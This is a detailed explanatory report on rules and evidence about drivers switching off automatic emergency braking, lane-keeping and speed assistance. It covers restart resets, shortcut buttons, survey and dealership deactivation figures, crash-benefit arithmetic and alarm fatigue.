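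Automatic switch-off is for situations where the system would be useless or a nuisance. UNECE's examples are driving off-road, being towed, going through a car wash, and running on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which workshops test cars. The Commission's list for ELK adds towing a trailer. The manufacturer must submit its own list for approval, and the system must switch back on as soon as the situation ends. The recital says a system should be off only for as long as the problem lasts, and automatic switch-off comes much closer to this aim than manual switch-off. However, it works only for problems the car can detect, and a car that could reliably detect misleading road markings at roadworks would not need its system switched off there.

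### The American standard

The US rule on AEB is stricter. NHTSA's Standard No. 127, as adopted in 2024, prohibits manufacturers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to switch AEB off. Law enforcement vehicles are exempt from this ban because their drivers sometimes have to make contact with another car on purpose. Manufacturers may also fit controls that disable AEB as a side effect, such as a towing mode, if the system cannot work safely with a trailer attached.

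NHTSA gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply with the standard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade association, challenged it in court in January 2025, so the terms that apply in 2029 may differ from those of 2024.

An ordinary American driver whose car brakes when nothing is in the way would only be able to override the braking. In Europe the same driver could also switch AEB off at the next stop, if the car has a control for it. The UN conditions begin with the words "when a vehicle is equipped with a means to manually deactivate", so a manufacturer could leave the control out and sell the same design in Europe and the United States. Without an off switch, the driver has to put up with every fault in the detection software until a repair or an update. NHTSA's approach therefore relies more than the European one on AEB rarely making mistakes.

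### What counts as a new start

Before the General Safety Regulation, EU rules for automatic braking in trucks and buses required the system to switch back on at each new ignition cycle. They also required a constant light to show when the system was off.

An ignition cycle is harder to recognise in the many cars whose engines stop at traffic lights and restart by themselves, and in electric cars, which have no engine to start. UNECE has therefore changed the wording for AEB several times. The original text of Regulation No. 152 used "each new ignition cycle". GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2021) records an adopted amendment under which AEB need not come back on after an automatic restart by a stop-start system.

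The version the European Union (2024) published in its Official Journal refers to each new engine start "or run cycle". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the carmakers' association had asked the UN working party in 2022 what this phrase meant, and the working party backed one of the interpretations and asked for particular care with the French translation. The newest text, in the Australian Government's draft, uses "each initiation of the powertrain" and again excludes automatic restarts.

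ELK and ISA follow the General Safety Regulation directly. This regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), defines the master control switch as the device that switches on the electronics of a parked car. The definition doesn't mention an engine or a key, so it also covers electric cars.

In everyday driving the definitions mostly lead to the same result:

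- At a red light, the engine stops and restarts by itself. Everything the driver has switched off stays off.
- At a petrol station, the driver turns the car off, pays and starts it again. Everything comes back.
- Outside a school, a parent leaves the car running while a child gets out. Nothing comes back.

If a driver stalls a manual car at a junction and restarts the engine by hand, that counts as a new start of the powertrain, so AEB should come back on. ELK and ISA need not, on a literal reading, because the electronics stayed on the whole time.

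Restarting the car turns the system back on, however short the stop. In the approval test for AEB, the tester turns the ignition on, switches AEB off and checks that the light showing it is off comes on. The tester then turns the ignition off and on again and checks that the light has gone out. If the car has a key, it stays in the lock throughout.

This makes the reset a poor match for people's reasons for switching the system off. A courier who turns the van off at sixty addresses a day gets sixty resets, perhaps all within the same badly marked district, while a driver on a long motorway journey gets none. A reset after a certain distance, or one triggered by a speed as in the German proposal, would fit some of these cases better. However, drivers can predict a reset that happens when they start the car. A lane-keeping system that came back on after 50 km, in the middle of a bend, could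 startle a driver who had forgotten about it.

### Why the car may not remember the setting

Cars store seat positions, radio stations and the driver's preferred temperature. They could just as easily store the driver's choice to keep ELK off, but the restart reset requires ELK to switch back on at the next start.

The main argument for this is the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option applies if they do nothing. In workplace pensions, the standard example, far more employees save when the employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out than when they have to sign up themselves. People put off small efforts, forget about them, or take the default as a recommendation.

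If the car remembered the setting, the default effect would tend to keep the safety system off. A driver who switched ELK off at roadworks in March could still be driving without it in October, having forgotten about it. With the reset, a driver who switches the system off in annoyance loses its protection for at most the rest of that drive, because it turns back on automatically at the next start.

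The reset also protects people who drive the car after someone else has switched the system off, such as a partner, a colleague using a pool car, the next rental customer or a second-hand buyer. Without it, they would inherit the off setting, and they might notice the dashboard light but not know what it means. Protecting them is probably the strongest reason for the reset, even if it does nothing for the driver who switched the system off.

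The comparison with pensions is limited because employees opt out once, while drivers who dislike ISA find it switched on again at every start. The reset therefore keeps systems on mainly for drivers who are mildly annoyed or forgetful. Drivers who are strongly annoyed will keep switching them off, and will resent having to do so a little more each time.

UNECE and the Commission seem to recognise that making a system harder to switch off is not enough, because they also try to give drivers fewer reasons to do so. The introduction to Regulation No. 152 states that false warnings and false braking should not be so common "that they encourage the driver to switch the system off". The European Commission said it did not require ELK to correct the steering at dashed lines because unnecessary interventions may prompt drivers to switch the system off and lose its benefit.

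### When switching off becomes a routine

When a driver switches a system off at every start, the steps involved gradually stop prompting a decision. In the first week, the driver has to find the control and confirm the choice, and may think about whether it is a good idea. After two months, the driver does it as automatically as fastening the seat belt, and will also switch lane-keeping off before a long night drive on which it might be badly needed.

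According to EUR-Lex, manufacturers must report how long intelligent speed assistance (ISA) stays on, on average, before the driver switches it off, which could show how common it is to switch it off out of habit. They must also report the share of time or distance driven with ISA on and off, separately for systems that use sound, vibration, pedal feedback and speed control. Drivers who typically switch ISA off within half a minute of starting are probably doing it out of habit, while those who take twenty minutes are probably reacting to something on the road.

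An average can hide the difference, though. Suppose half of all switch-offs happen after 10 seconds and the other half after 40 minutes. The average is about 20 minutes, which describes neither group. The distribution, or even just the share of switch-offs in the first minute, would be much more useful to the Commission when it reviews the regulation in 2027.

The more serious objection is that switching a system off takes the driver's eyes off the road. If finding and confirming a menu option takes five seconds, a car at 80 km/h travels about 110 metres while the driver is looking at the road only part of the time. The same task is harmless in a parked car, so the danger depends on where drivers use the menus as well as on how long the menus are.

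The AEB rules largely avoid the problem through the 10 km/h limit, but it is more likely with ELK and ISA. In a presentation on the draft ISA rules, ETSC called for letting drivers switch ISA off only when the vehicle is stationary, and for keeping the speed limit display on permanently. The standstill requirement would remove the temptation to use a menu at speed, but it could also encourage drivers to switch ISA off before leaving, just in case, because they know they can't do it on the motorway. They would then drive the whole way without it, whereas under the present rules they can wait to see whether it causes trouble.

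A quick physical control is probably better for systems that drivers have a legitimate reason to switch off while moving. Drivers hardly need to look away from the road to use a button that they can find by touch and hold down for two seconds, and this satisfies the Commission's definition of two deliberate actions. But such a button also makes it easier to switch the system off for no good reason. Regulators have to decide whether they are more concerned about drivers looking away or about needless switching off, and the rules in force leave that decision to each manufacturer.

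### Shortcut buttons

Some manufacturers have tried to shorten the routine. The best-known example is the MySafety button in cars by Renault and its sister brand Dacia, described in Linternaute's *Renault et Dacia suppriment avec un seul bouton les alertes sonores* (2026). The driver chooses once which assistance systems to keep on. The car still starts with everything on, as the law requires. Two presses of a small button to the left of the steering wheel then apply the saved choice.

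The French news site Linternaute is enthusiastic about a button that its testers first tried in a Renault Scenic in 2024. It writes that drivers can use the button to switch off all the driving aids very quickly. In most other makes, according to the site, the driver or a passenger has to search the menus on the central screen, switch the systems off one by one, and do it all again after the next start.

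The saved choice does not break the restart reset, because nothing goes off until the driver acts. Two presses should also count as two deliberate actions, given that a single long press does. "One at a time" is harder to satisfy, and whether the button complies depends on what the driver can include in the saved choice:

- If it contains ISA, the distraction warning and ELK, only one system from Article 7(4) goes off, and the button seems lawful.
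- If it contains both ELK and AEB, two such systems go off at once, which is what the article forbids on a plain reading.

Linternaute doesn't list the systems the button covers, and "all the driving aids" may be a journalist's shorthand. A simple explanation for the button's approval would be that it doesn't cover AEB. The 10 km/h limit would also prevent the button from switching AEB off once the car is moving, whatever settings the driver has saved.

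A manufacturer could instead argue that the driver did choose the systems one at a time, when setting up the preferences. This defence is weak because the article concerns how drivers can switch systems off, and the double press switches them off together. If one careful selection in the showroom were enough for the next ten years, the condition would have very little effect.

The EU doesn't seem about to settle the question. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a March compromise text on simplifying vehicle rules, would change the General Safety Regulation only by exempting some electric trucks from speed limiters.

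The button also makes it easy to confuse switching a system off with muting it. Linternaute's headline is about getting rid of audible alerts, but the article describes switching off the systems themselves. Many drivers probably think these are the same. A driver who is only tired of the beeping can mute ELK and keep the steering correction.

The shortcut would be much easier to justify under the rules if it muted warnings instead of switching systems off. The "one at a time" requirement and the required sequence of actions apply only to switching off, so a manufacturer could let drivers mute ELK, AEB and every other system with one press. The least harmful version of the button would mute by default and switch off only the systems that the driver had specifically added. A driver who pressed it out of habit would then silence some warnings but still have most of the protection.

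### A year of switching off

Because of the reset, a driver who starts the car four times every day and wants ELK and ISA off must switch them off at 1,460 starts a year.

We assume that the menu takes six presses: one to open the vehicle settings, one to open the driver-assistance page, and two for each of the two systems, to select it and confirm. We also assume that these six presses take ten seconds in total, a long press on a dedicated button takes two seconds, and a double press on a shortcut takes one.

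| Method | Presses per start | Presses per year | Time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 6 | 8,760 | About 4 hours |
| Two dedicated buttons, each pressed and held | 2 | 2,920 | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Shortcut with a saved choice, pressed twice | 2 | 2,920 | About 25 minutes |

The times are assumptions, and a driver who knows the menu well may need only half as long. The number of presses is less of a guess, and by that measure most of the burden comes from the menu. Two ordinary buttons need no more presses than the shortcut, and they clearly satisfy "one at a time" because each switches off one system.

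The three methods also differ in how well they preserve the default. A driver who finds ELK only slightly irritating won't spend ten seconds in menus at every start to switch it off, so ELK will stay on. A shortcut that takes one second will deter hardly anyone who has taken the trouble to set it up. The reset then has little effect on that driver and mainly protects other people who use the car and don't know about the shortcut.

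The courier with sixty stops a day would need 360 presses in the same menu, which would take ten minutes of every working day. Few people would keep that up. Some would leave the systems on and learn to ignore the warnings, and others would leave the van running at the kerb so that the systems stay off.

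## How many drivers switch systems off and what that costs

Researchers have measured how often drivers switch systems off by checking the settings of cars brought in for service and by asking drivers. An American dealership study found lane systems off in 13% of cars, while a German survey of truck drivers put the figure for lane-keeping at 56%. Much of that gap comes from what each study counted as "off".

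### Cars observed at dealerships

The best observational evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025) checked the settings of more than 2,000 vehicles from six manufacturers and model years 2017 to 2023, at dealerships around Washington, DC, in 2023. AEB was on in 93% of them and lane departure systems (a warning, a steering correction or both) in 87%. Visual speed warnings were on in 71%, but audible ones in only 14% of the vehicles that had them.

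The lane result is a large change from about eight years earlier, when IIHS checked 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers and found lane systems on in 51% (*Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, 2017). In a still earlier study of Hondas, only a third had lane departure warning on, though all but one had forward collision warning on, which alerts the driver to a likely crash ahead. So even then drivers were rejecting lane departure warning rather than assistance in general.

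IIHS attributes the rise partly to better design and partly to growing acceptance of these systems. Warning-only systems were the most common type in the earlier study and the least likely to be on, but they made up just 1% of the later sample. Only one model in the earlier study, a Volvo, had its off switch in a menu, where drivers had to go through several steps to reach it, and its lane system was on in 86% of cases. By 2023, a little more than half of the vehicles had the switch in a menu. Four of the six manufacturers in the later study used mainly vibration warnings or offered them as an option, and systems from the two that used only lights and sounds were substantially less likely to be on. The difference was smaller in the earlier study, where 54% of systems with vibration warnings were on, compared with 46% of those with sound.

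These changes happened at the same time, so the study can't show how much each contributed. For example, a manufacturer that moved the switch into a menu may also have made the steering correction gentler. Still, lane systems were on in 56% of one manufacturer's vehicles and 99% of another's in the same city and year. Different brands attract different buyers, but design probably explains a good part of a gap that wide.

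The 87% includes vehicles whose drivers had kept the warning but disabled the steering correction. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) puts the share with the correction on at 76%, which is a better measure of how many cars would steer themselves back. The 14% for audible speed warnings leaves 86% without them, and some of those owners may never have switched them off. IIHS recommends that manufacturers deliver cars with speed warnings enabled, which suggests that some don't, and an owner who never opens the menu then drives without the sound.

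For European purposes, the study's most important limit is that Cox and colleagues looked only at systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of the EU's restart reset. Its method would hardly work in a new European car, because ELK would be on when a mechanic started the car, even if the driver had switched it off on the way to the dealership. The American figures do show that most drivers will leave a tolerable lane system on even when switching it off once would keep it off for good. However, the figures come from one metropolitan area and from owners who have fairly new cars serviced at a dealership.

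### What drivers report

Surveys usually ask about lane-keeping assist, a broader term than ELK that also covers routine corrections when no collision is imminent.

The consumer organisation Which? had Deltapoll survey about 1,560 UK car owners in January 2025. According to Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*, 54% said they turned off one or more of five assistance systems at least some of the time. The figures for individual systems were 46% for speed assistance, 42% for lane-keeping, 34% for AEB, 32% for drowsiness or attention monitoring and 30% for blind-spot monitoring. Passingham's *Is technology ruining new cars?* describes the 54% as a share of drivers who have at least one such feature, not of all drivers.

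The Australian insurer AAMI commissioned a survey of 2,007 drivers in June 2025, and one in five said they had disabled safety features. AAMI's *Car safety features giving Aussie drivers the ick* (2025) reports that 45% of that group had turned off or turned down lane systems, 17% adaptive cruise control and 16% AEB. Among all drivers surveyed, that is about 9% for lane systems and 3% for AEB.

Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025) write in *Driver assist technology saves lives* that nearly 45% of drivers report having turned lane-keeping off. This figure probably comes from AAMI. If so, it is a percentage of a smaller group than all drivers, and the claim overstates the share about fivefold.

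In a survey of 507 truck drivers commissioned by the German Road Safety Council, DVR (2026), 59% said they switched assistance systems off at least some of the time. Trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems* divides these into 19% who do so frequently and 40% who do so occasionally. The system most commonly switched off was lane-keeping assist at 56%, followed by ISA at 16%, adaptive cruise control at 15%, turning assistants at 8% and emergency braking at just under 5%.

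The 56% figure for lane-keeping is hard to interpret because sources describe it differently. DVR describes it as the share of drivers who regularly deactivate the system, Trans.info as the share who do not use it regularly, and ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) as the share who turn it off. DVR's article also doesn't state which drivers the percentage is based on. If it is based on all 507, "regularly" is hard to reconcile with the 19% who frequently switch any system off. If it is based only on the 59% who disable something, about 33% of all the drivers switch lane-keeping off.

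The insurer Allianz got similar overall results from truck and van drivers in five countries in 2024. The share switching systems off was 54% in the UK and France, 50% in Germany, 48% in Spain and 47% in Italy (CV Show News, *Drivers are switching off useful safety systems*, 2024). These figures combine drivers who answered "often" with those who answered "sometimes"; Motor Transport's *Half of UK truck drivers switch off safety assistance systems* shows this for the British figure.

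The largest survey is MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), with 13,374 responses, mostly from Germany and Austria. It found that 30.7% of drivers actively switch lane-keeping assist off, against 12.8% for adaptive cruise control. About 30% said they do not use lane-keeping at all. These two lane-keeping groups presumably overlap, so their percentages can't be added. The respondents were members of motoring clubs, according to FIA, the clubs' international federation, which commissioned the study. Club members may care more about cars than the average driver, which could bias the results despite the large sample.

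| Study | Who or what | Meaning of "off" | Lane system | AEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Over 2,000 US vehicles | Off on arrival at the dealership | 13% | 7% |
| Which? | UK drivers with the feature | Off at least some of the time | 42% | 34% |
| AAMI | 2,007 Australian drivers | Has turned it off or down | About 9% | About 3% |
| MdynamiX | 13,374 motoring-club members | Actively switches it off | 30.7% | Not covered |
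| DVR | 507 German truck drivers | "Regularly" deactivated, base unclear | 56% | 4.6% |

### Why the figures differ

The two results differ mostly because Which? counted drivers who switch lane-keeping off at least some of the time, while the American study measured how often it was off. A driver who switches it off on one trip in ten is included in Which?'s 42%, but random checks of that car would find the system on nine times out of ten. If the 42% have it off on an average of 30% of their trips, lane-keeping is off on about 13% of all trips, the same as in the American study. The 30% is an assumption, but it shows that the two results needn't conflict.

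The share of driving done with the system off matters much more for safety than the share of drivers who have ever switched it off. None of the surveys measures the share of driving directly. The German truck survey comes closest, with twice as many drivers saying they switched the system off "occasionally" as "frequently".

Turning the system back on at every restart also affects what people report. An American who dislikes lane-keeping can switch it off once and forget about it, whereas a British driver with a recent car has to switch it off on every trip and is likely to remember doing so. The same level of dislike could therefore lead to more reports of switching off in Britain but less driving with the system off.

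Which?'s figure of a third of drivers switching off AEB is hard to believe as it stands, because the system rarely does anything noticeable and, in cars built to the current UN rules, drivers can only switch it off at or below 10 km/h. Some may have turned off the collision warning, or the automatic braking that works when the car reverses, and reported that as AEB. Drivers often don't know which systems they have, and 12% of the German truck drivers could not say exactly. The 7% is easier to trust because an observer at a dealership doesn't depend on drivers' knowledge.

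Ranking countries on these figures is therefore risky. Australia's one in five and Britain's 54% might differ because the cars differ, but they might just as well differ because the survey questions did, with one about having disabled features and the other about doing so "at least some of the time".

### The reasons drivers give

In nearly every survey, annoyance is the most common reason drivers give for switching systems off. Of the Australians who had disabled a feature, 69% called the features annoying, distracting or too sensitive. In the German truck survey, 53% of all drivers said that warnings, interventions or errors bothered or distracted them.

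MdynamiX found that 54.4% of drivers named unpleasant interventions as a reason for switching lane-keeping off, 32.8% named a lack of reliability and 27.9% named unpleasant warnings. (Drivers could give more than one reason.) Drivers named interventions almost twice as often as warnings, which limits what the EU's muting rule can achieve. The share naming interventions was 62.5% among Germans and 30.9% among Danes.

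Some drivers think the system is dangerous. Which? found that half of those who turned lane-keeping off did so because they considered it dangerous, annoying or distracting, but it didn't give separate figures for each reason. It describes a 75-year-old driver whose car corrected the steering when she crossed the centre line to get around parked cars. She called the sudden spinning of the wheel "terrifying". Passingham writes that one such incident can be enough to make a driver lose faith in the technology. The fear is sometimes reasonable. Richard Schram, Euro NCAP's technical director, told Passingham that some versions had been overly aggressive and had created additional risks, and Haghani and colleagues cite Australasian tests in which some cars steered abruptly and were hard to override.

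People seem able to distrust a system without switching it off. Just under 37% of the German truck drivers tended not to trust the systems or did not trust them at all, but only 13% of the Australians who had disabled a feature gave distrust as a reason. MdynamiX's respondents rated their trust in lane-keeping at 2.80 on a five-point scale and in adaptive cruise control at 3.76.

Some drivers say they don't need the help. This was the main reason for switching off speed assistance in the Which? survey, and 23% of the Australians also gave it. It is probably the hardest reason to answer, because everyday experience is poor evidence of what a system is worth. A driver may go for decades without a crash that lane-keeping would have prevented, but gets needless corrections every week.

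DVR puts much of the blame on a lack of training. About 32% of its truck drivers had received no instruction, 45% had learned informally from colleagues, and only about 24% had received official training. MdynamiX found a strong link between familiarity and satisfaction. Drivers who felt very familiar with lane-keeping gave it 3.49 out of 5, while unfamiliar drivers gave it 1.80.

Neither result shows that training would keep systems on. Drivers who dislike lane-keeping and switch it off have little chance to become familiar with it, so switching it off could cause unfamiliarity rather than result from it. The published accounts of the survey don't compare switch-off rates between trained and untrained truck drivers, which would be the obvious test. Drivers in Denmark are both better informed and less likely to switch lane-keeping off, but their knowledge may not be the reason. Almost 95%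 of the Danish respondents were men, who rated the systems higher across the whole survey, and MdynamiX also points to Denmark's good roads and young, well-equipped cars.

Training also can't fix a system that intervenes too much, and manufacturers have some incentive to build one. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham told Passingham that his organisation looks for the safest and most insurable car, not the one with the fewest false interventions, and that these goals often conflict. A system that intervenes earlier can look safer in an assessment but annoy drivers more. According to Passingham, expensive cars with many sensors can meet both goals, but cheaper ones struggle to.

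### Calculating the loss

The simplest estimate of what switching off costs is a multiplication:

crash reduction across all equipped cars = crash reduction when the system is on × share of driving with it on

A lane system that prevents 20% of the relevant crashes when it is on would prevent 200 out of every 1,000 if it were always on. At the 51% activation rate in the earlier IIHS study, it would prevent 102, and at 87% it would prevent 174. At the stricter figure of 76%, which counts only cars that would actually correct the steering, it would prevent 152.

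IIHS estimates that lane departure systems could be relevant to as many as 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles. With the same 20% effectiveness, the systems would prevent about 2.3% of all fatal passenger-vehicle crashes at 51% activation and about 4% at 87%. The increase in activation between the two studies would therefore prevent roughly one more fatal crash in sixty, without any advance in the technology.

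The formula also implies that a gentler intervention can prevent more crashes than a stronger one if drivers leave it on more. Suppose one system prevents 20% of relevant crashes when switched on, but annoys drivers so much that it is on for only 60% of driving, while a gentler one prevents 16% and is on for 90%. The first would reduce relevant crashes by 12% and the second by 14.4%. A test that measures performance only with everything switched on would wrongly rank the first system higher.

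Visual speed warnings were on in 71% of cars and audible ones in 14%, so an audible warning would have to be about five times as effective as a visual one to prevent the same number of crashes overall. Cox and colleagues describe audible warnings as effective at reducing speeding, and IIHS notes that drivers can easily miss a purely visual one, so a large difference in effect is possible, though perhaps not a fivefold one. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026) attributes 29% of American road deaths in 2024 to speed-related crashes, a category that includes racing and driving too fast for the conditions.

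Drivers surely don't switch systems off at random, but all these calculations assume they do. MdynamiX's respondents were much less satisfied with lane-keeping on country roads than on motorways. DVR says around 60% of Germany's road deaths happen on country roads. If a driver covers half of each year's distance on motorways with the system on and half on country roads with it off, the activation rate by distance is 50%, which suggests a 10% reduction in the example above. But if 80% of that driver's risk of leaving the lane is on country roads, the real reduction is only 4%.

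Drivers who exceed the limit most often hear the most ISA warnings, so they have the strongest reason to switch the system off. If they do, the safety benefit lost would be larger than the activation rate suggests. It would be smaller if the people who switch a system off are mostly careful drivers on roads where it makes mistakes. There is little evidence on which effect is stronger.

Switching a system off can also disable more than the driver intended. According to Passingham, many cars don't let drivers turn off routine lane-keeping without also turning off the emergency function. The EU requires only the emergency function, but Euro NCAP takes points away from cars that lack the routine one or don't activate it by default, so nearly all new British cars have both. Separate controls would be a cheap way to prevent the loss of emergency lane-keeping, since drivers annoyed by the routine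 corrections could turn off only those.

### What published estimates already include

The multiplication is only right if the first number describes a system that is switched on. Most large crash studies measure something else.

The best American data come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US Department of Transportation share data through MITRE, a non-profit organisation. The carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles, which the partnership linked to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states (MITRE, 2025). The equipment records show which systems the factory installed but not whether they were on at the time of the crash, so a car whose owner had disabled lane-keeping years earlier counts as a car with lane-keeping.

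The resulting estimates therefore already include the effect of switching off, and multiplying them by an activation rate would count that effect twice. Dividing by the activation rate instead estimates the effect of a system when it is on.

| Estimate for equipped vehicles | Reduction | Implied reduction if always on |
|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning with AEB, front-to-rear crashes | 49% | About 53%, if on in 93% |
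| AEB, rear-end crashes with injuries | Up to 60% | Up to about 65%, if on in 93% |
| Lane departure warning with lane-keeping assist, single-vehicle road departures | 8% | About 9%, if on in 87%; about 16%, if on in 51% |

The first and third reductions are from MITRE's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (2024). The second is from PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, which found the largest effect in the newest cars (model years 2021 to 2023). Nobody recorded activation rates for the vehicles in the crash data, so the table uses rates from the two IIHS studies, and its last column is only a rough guide.

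If every American driver left AEB on, the reduction in front-to-rear crashes would rise by only about four percentage points. Leaving lane-keeping systems on would bring a larger gain, at least proportionally. In the worse case, with half the systems off, drivers lost about half of the possible benefit.

But switching off can't explain why lane systems do so much less than AEB, because even at 16% they would still be far behind. IIHS suggests another reason is that incapacitation, for instance through sleep or illness, plays a role in a third of lane-drift crashes. Even with the system on, an incapacitated driver may not respond to a warning, or take back control after the car has steered itself back into the lane.

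Haghani and colleagues cite an international study that found a 19.1% lower crash rate with lane-keeping assist and a 10.7% lower rate of rear-end and intersection crashes with AEB, the reverse of the order in the American data. Differences in how the studies group crashes may partly explain this. Haghani and colleagues don't say whether the figures apply to systems that were fitted or to systems that were on, so it would be unwise to multiply the 19.1% by an activation rate until that is clear. The same study linked adaptive cruise control to an 8% higher crash rate, so a high activation rate is good only if the system makes driving safer.

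### The Commission's evaluation in 2027

The European Commission will have to address these questions in an evaluation due by 7 July 2027 and every five years after that. Under Article 14 of the General Safety Regulation, the evaluation is to cover the systems' penetration rates, user convenience, ISA's error rate and whether the systems act as intended.

The Commission committed to carrying out the evaluation in 2027 in its 2026 mid-point review of road safety policy, and ETSC (2026) welcomed the commitment. The Commission doesn't appear to have published any preparatory findings yet.

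Penetration, the share of vehicles that have a system, is a weak measure once the law makes the system compulsory. Every new car must now have ELK, so penetration would be the same even if every driver switched it off. The activation rate is the figure that matters, but Article 14 doesn't mention it. The Commission will have some activation data for ISA from the manufacturers' reports. For ELK, which drivers dislike at least as much, it will probably have to rely on surveys or commission its own measurements.

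The law requires event data recorders in new cars to be able to record the state of all the car's safety systems around the time of a crash, and it allows national authorities to use the data for accident research. These data could fill the gap in the American studies. Suppose ELK is off for 20% of the distance driven but in 24% of the crashes where a car leaves its lane. Per kilometre, cars with ELK on would then have about 21% fewer of these crashes than cars with it off. The comparison would still mix the effect of the system with differences between drivers and roads, but it would be based on whether the system was actually on.

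How the Commission defines an ISA error will make a large difference to measured accuracy. Auto Express reports that Thatcham drove an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y for a little over 4,500 miles. The worst car displayed the correct limit for 91% of the distance and the best for 98%. Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink* reports that they scored 74% and 90% at the points where the limit changes.

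Measuring accuracy by distance makes the systems look better than they are, because most driving takes place well away from a change of limit. A car that reads one motorway sign correctly can be counted as correct for many kilometres. Drivers are more likely to remember the village where the car missed the sign, and the worst car missed about one change in four. If the Commission reports only the distance figure, it could conclude that ISA is over 90% accurate and be unable to explain why people switch it off.

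User convenience will be even harder to measure, since the regulation doesn't define it. The Commission has known about the problem since at least 2021, when participants in the consultation on the ISA rules asked whether the audible warning would annoy drivers in real conditions. Data on how often drivers switch a system off, how soon after starting and on which roads would be more useful for judging whether the rules work than a satisfaction survey. A survey would be easier, but dissatisfied drivers can still leave a system on. If the Commission doesn't collect this data in time for the 2027 report, it will have to wait for the next one, due in 2032.

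## Why drivers stop heeding warnings

Alarm fatigue means that after many false or needless warnings, people respond to later ones more slowly, more weakly or not at all. A driver who hears a lane departure warning, assumes it is another mistake and doesn't look up gets no more from it than one who has switched it off. Alarm fatigue is harder to measure than switching off, because a mechanic can't read it from the car's settings. A car with its systems on therefore counts as protected in an activation rate, even if the driver no longer reacts to them.

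### Hits, misses and false alarms

Alarm fatigue starts with how warnings are triggered. A forward collision warning uses camera and radar data to estimate how soon the car would hit the one in front, and sounds when that time falls below a threshold. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, distinguishes four outcomes: a hit (a warning before a real danger), a miss (a danger without a warning), a false alarm (a warning without a danger) and a correct rejection (no warning and no danger).

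Setting the threshold at three seconds before a predicted impact instead of two catches more dangers and gives the driver more time, but it also triggers warnings about cars that are about to turn off or speed up. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, calls this a fundamental trade-off and says early alerts turn out to be unnecessary either because the sensor was wrong or because the situation changed and the hazard went away. Better sensors help with the first cause, but the second would remain even with perfect sensors, since they can't measure what another driver is about to do.

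### Why most collision warnings come before nothing

Even a very accurate system gives mostly needless warnings if the danger is rare enough. The share of warnings that are true is

true share = (p × H) / (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

where p is the share of situations that are dangerous, H is the hit rate (the share of dangerous situations in which the system warns) and F is the false-alarm rate (the share of safe situations in which it warns).

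Suppose a system has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one situation in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million situations, 100 are dangerous, and the system warns in 99 of them. It also warns in 1% of the 999,900 safe situations, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only about 1% of the 10,098 warnings the driver hears are true.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous situations | Share of warnings that are true |
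|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 1 in 100 | 50% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth makes each warning about nine times as likely to be real, while raising the hit rate from 99% to 100% barely changes that likelihood. An engineer might reduce false alarms this much by raising the warning threshold and accepting a hit rate of 90%. Drivers would then have much better reason to react to warnings, but the system would miss ten dangers in every hundred instead of one.

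The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of warnings that are false. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 1% for this system even though 99% of its warnings are false.

Before collision warnings were common in cars, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that the probability of a collision given an alarm can be low, even when the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate. Song and Wolfe (2026) report in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* that data from natural driving have since confirmed that few warnings precede a near-collision.

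One in 10,000 is only an illustration, because nobody can count the "situations" in a drive. Rates per distance are more concrete. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, cite an American field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning on. They got about one warning per 100 miles, and 0.45 false alarms over the same distance. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would hear roughly 100 warnings, 45 of them false. Most of the other 55 would presumably concern a real vehicle that the driver would not have hit anyway.

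### False alarms and nuisance alarms

False alarms and nuisance alarms are different for the driver, although the formula above counts both as warnings without danger. A false alarm warns of something that isn't there, as when a shadow sets off a collision warning. A nuisance alarm is technically correct but unnecessary, such as a warning about a car ahead that the driver can see is about to turn off.

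Lees and Lee tested whether drivers treat nuisance alarms and false alarms alike. They had 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 each drive for 27 minutes through a simulated town. Sixteen had no warning system, and another sixteen had an accurate one that sounded only for the five real emergencies on the route. The other two groups got the same five true warnings plus twelve others, so only 29% of their warnings were true. For one group, the twelve were nuisance alarms (Lees and Lee call them "unnecessary alarms") tied to something visible, such as a parked car straightening up. For the other group, they were false alarms that seemed to come at random.

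Drivers braked for 82% of the nuisance alarms and slowed by about 12 km/h. They braked for 35% of the false alarms and slowed by less than 1 km/h. Trust doesn't explain the whole gap, because nuisance alarms, unlike false alarms, came with something to brake for.

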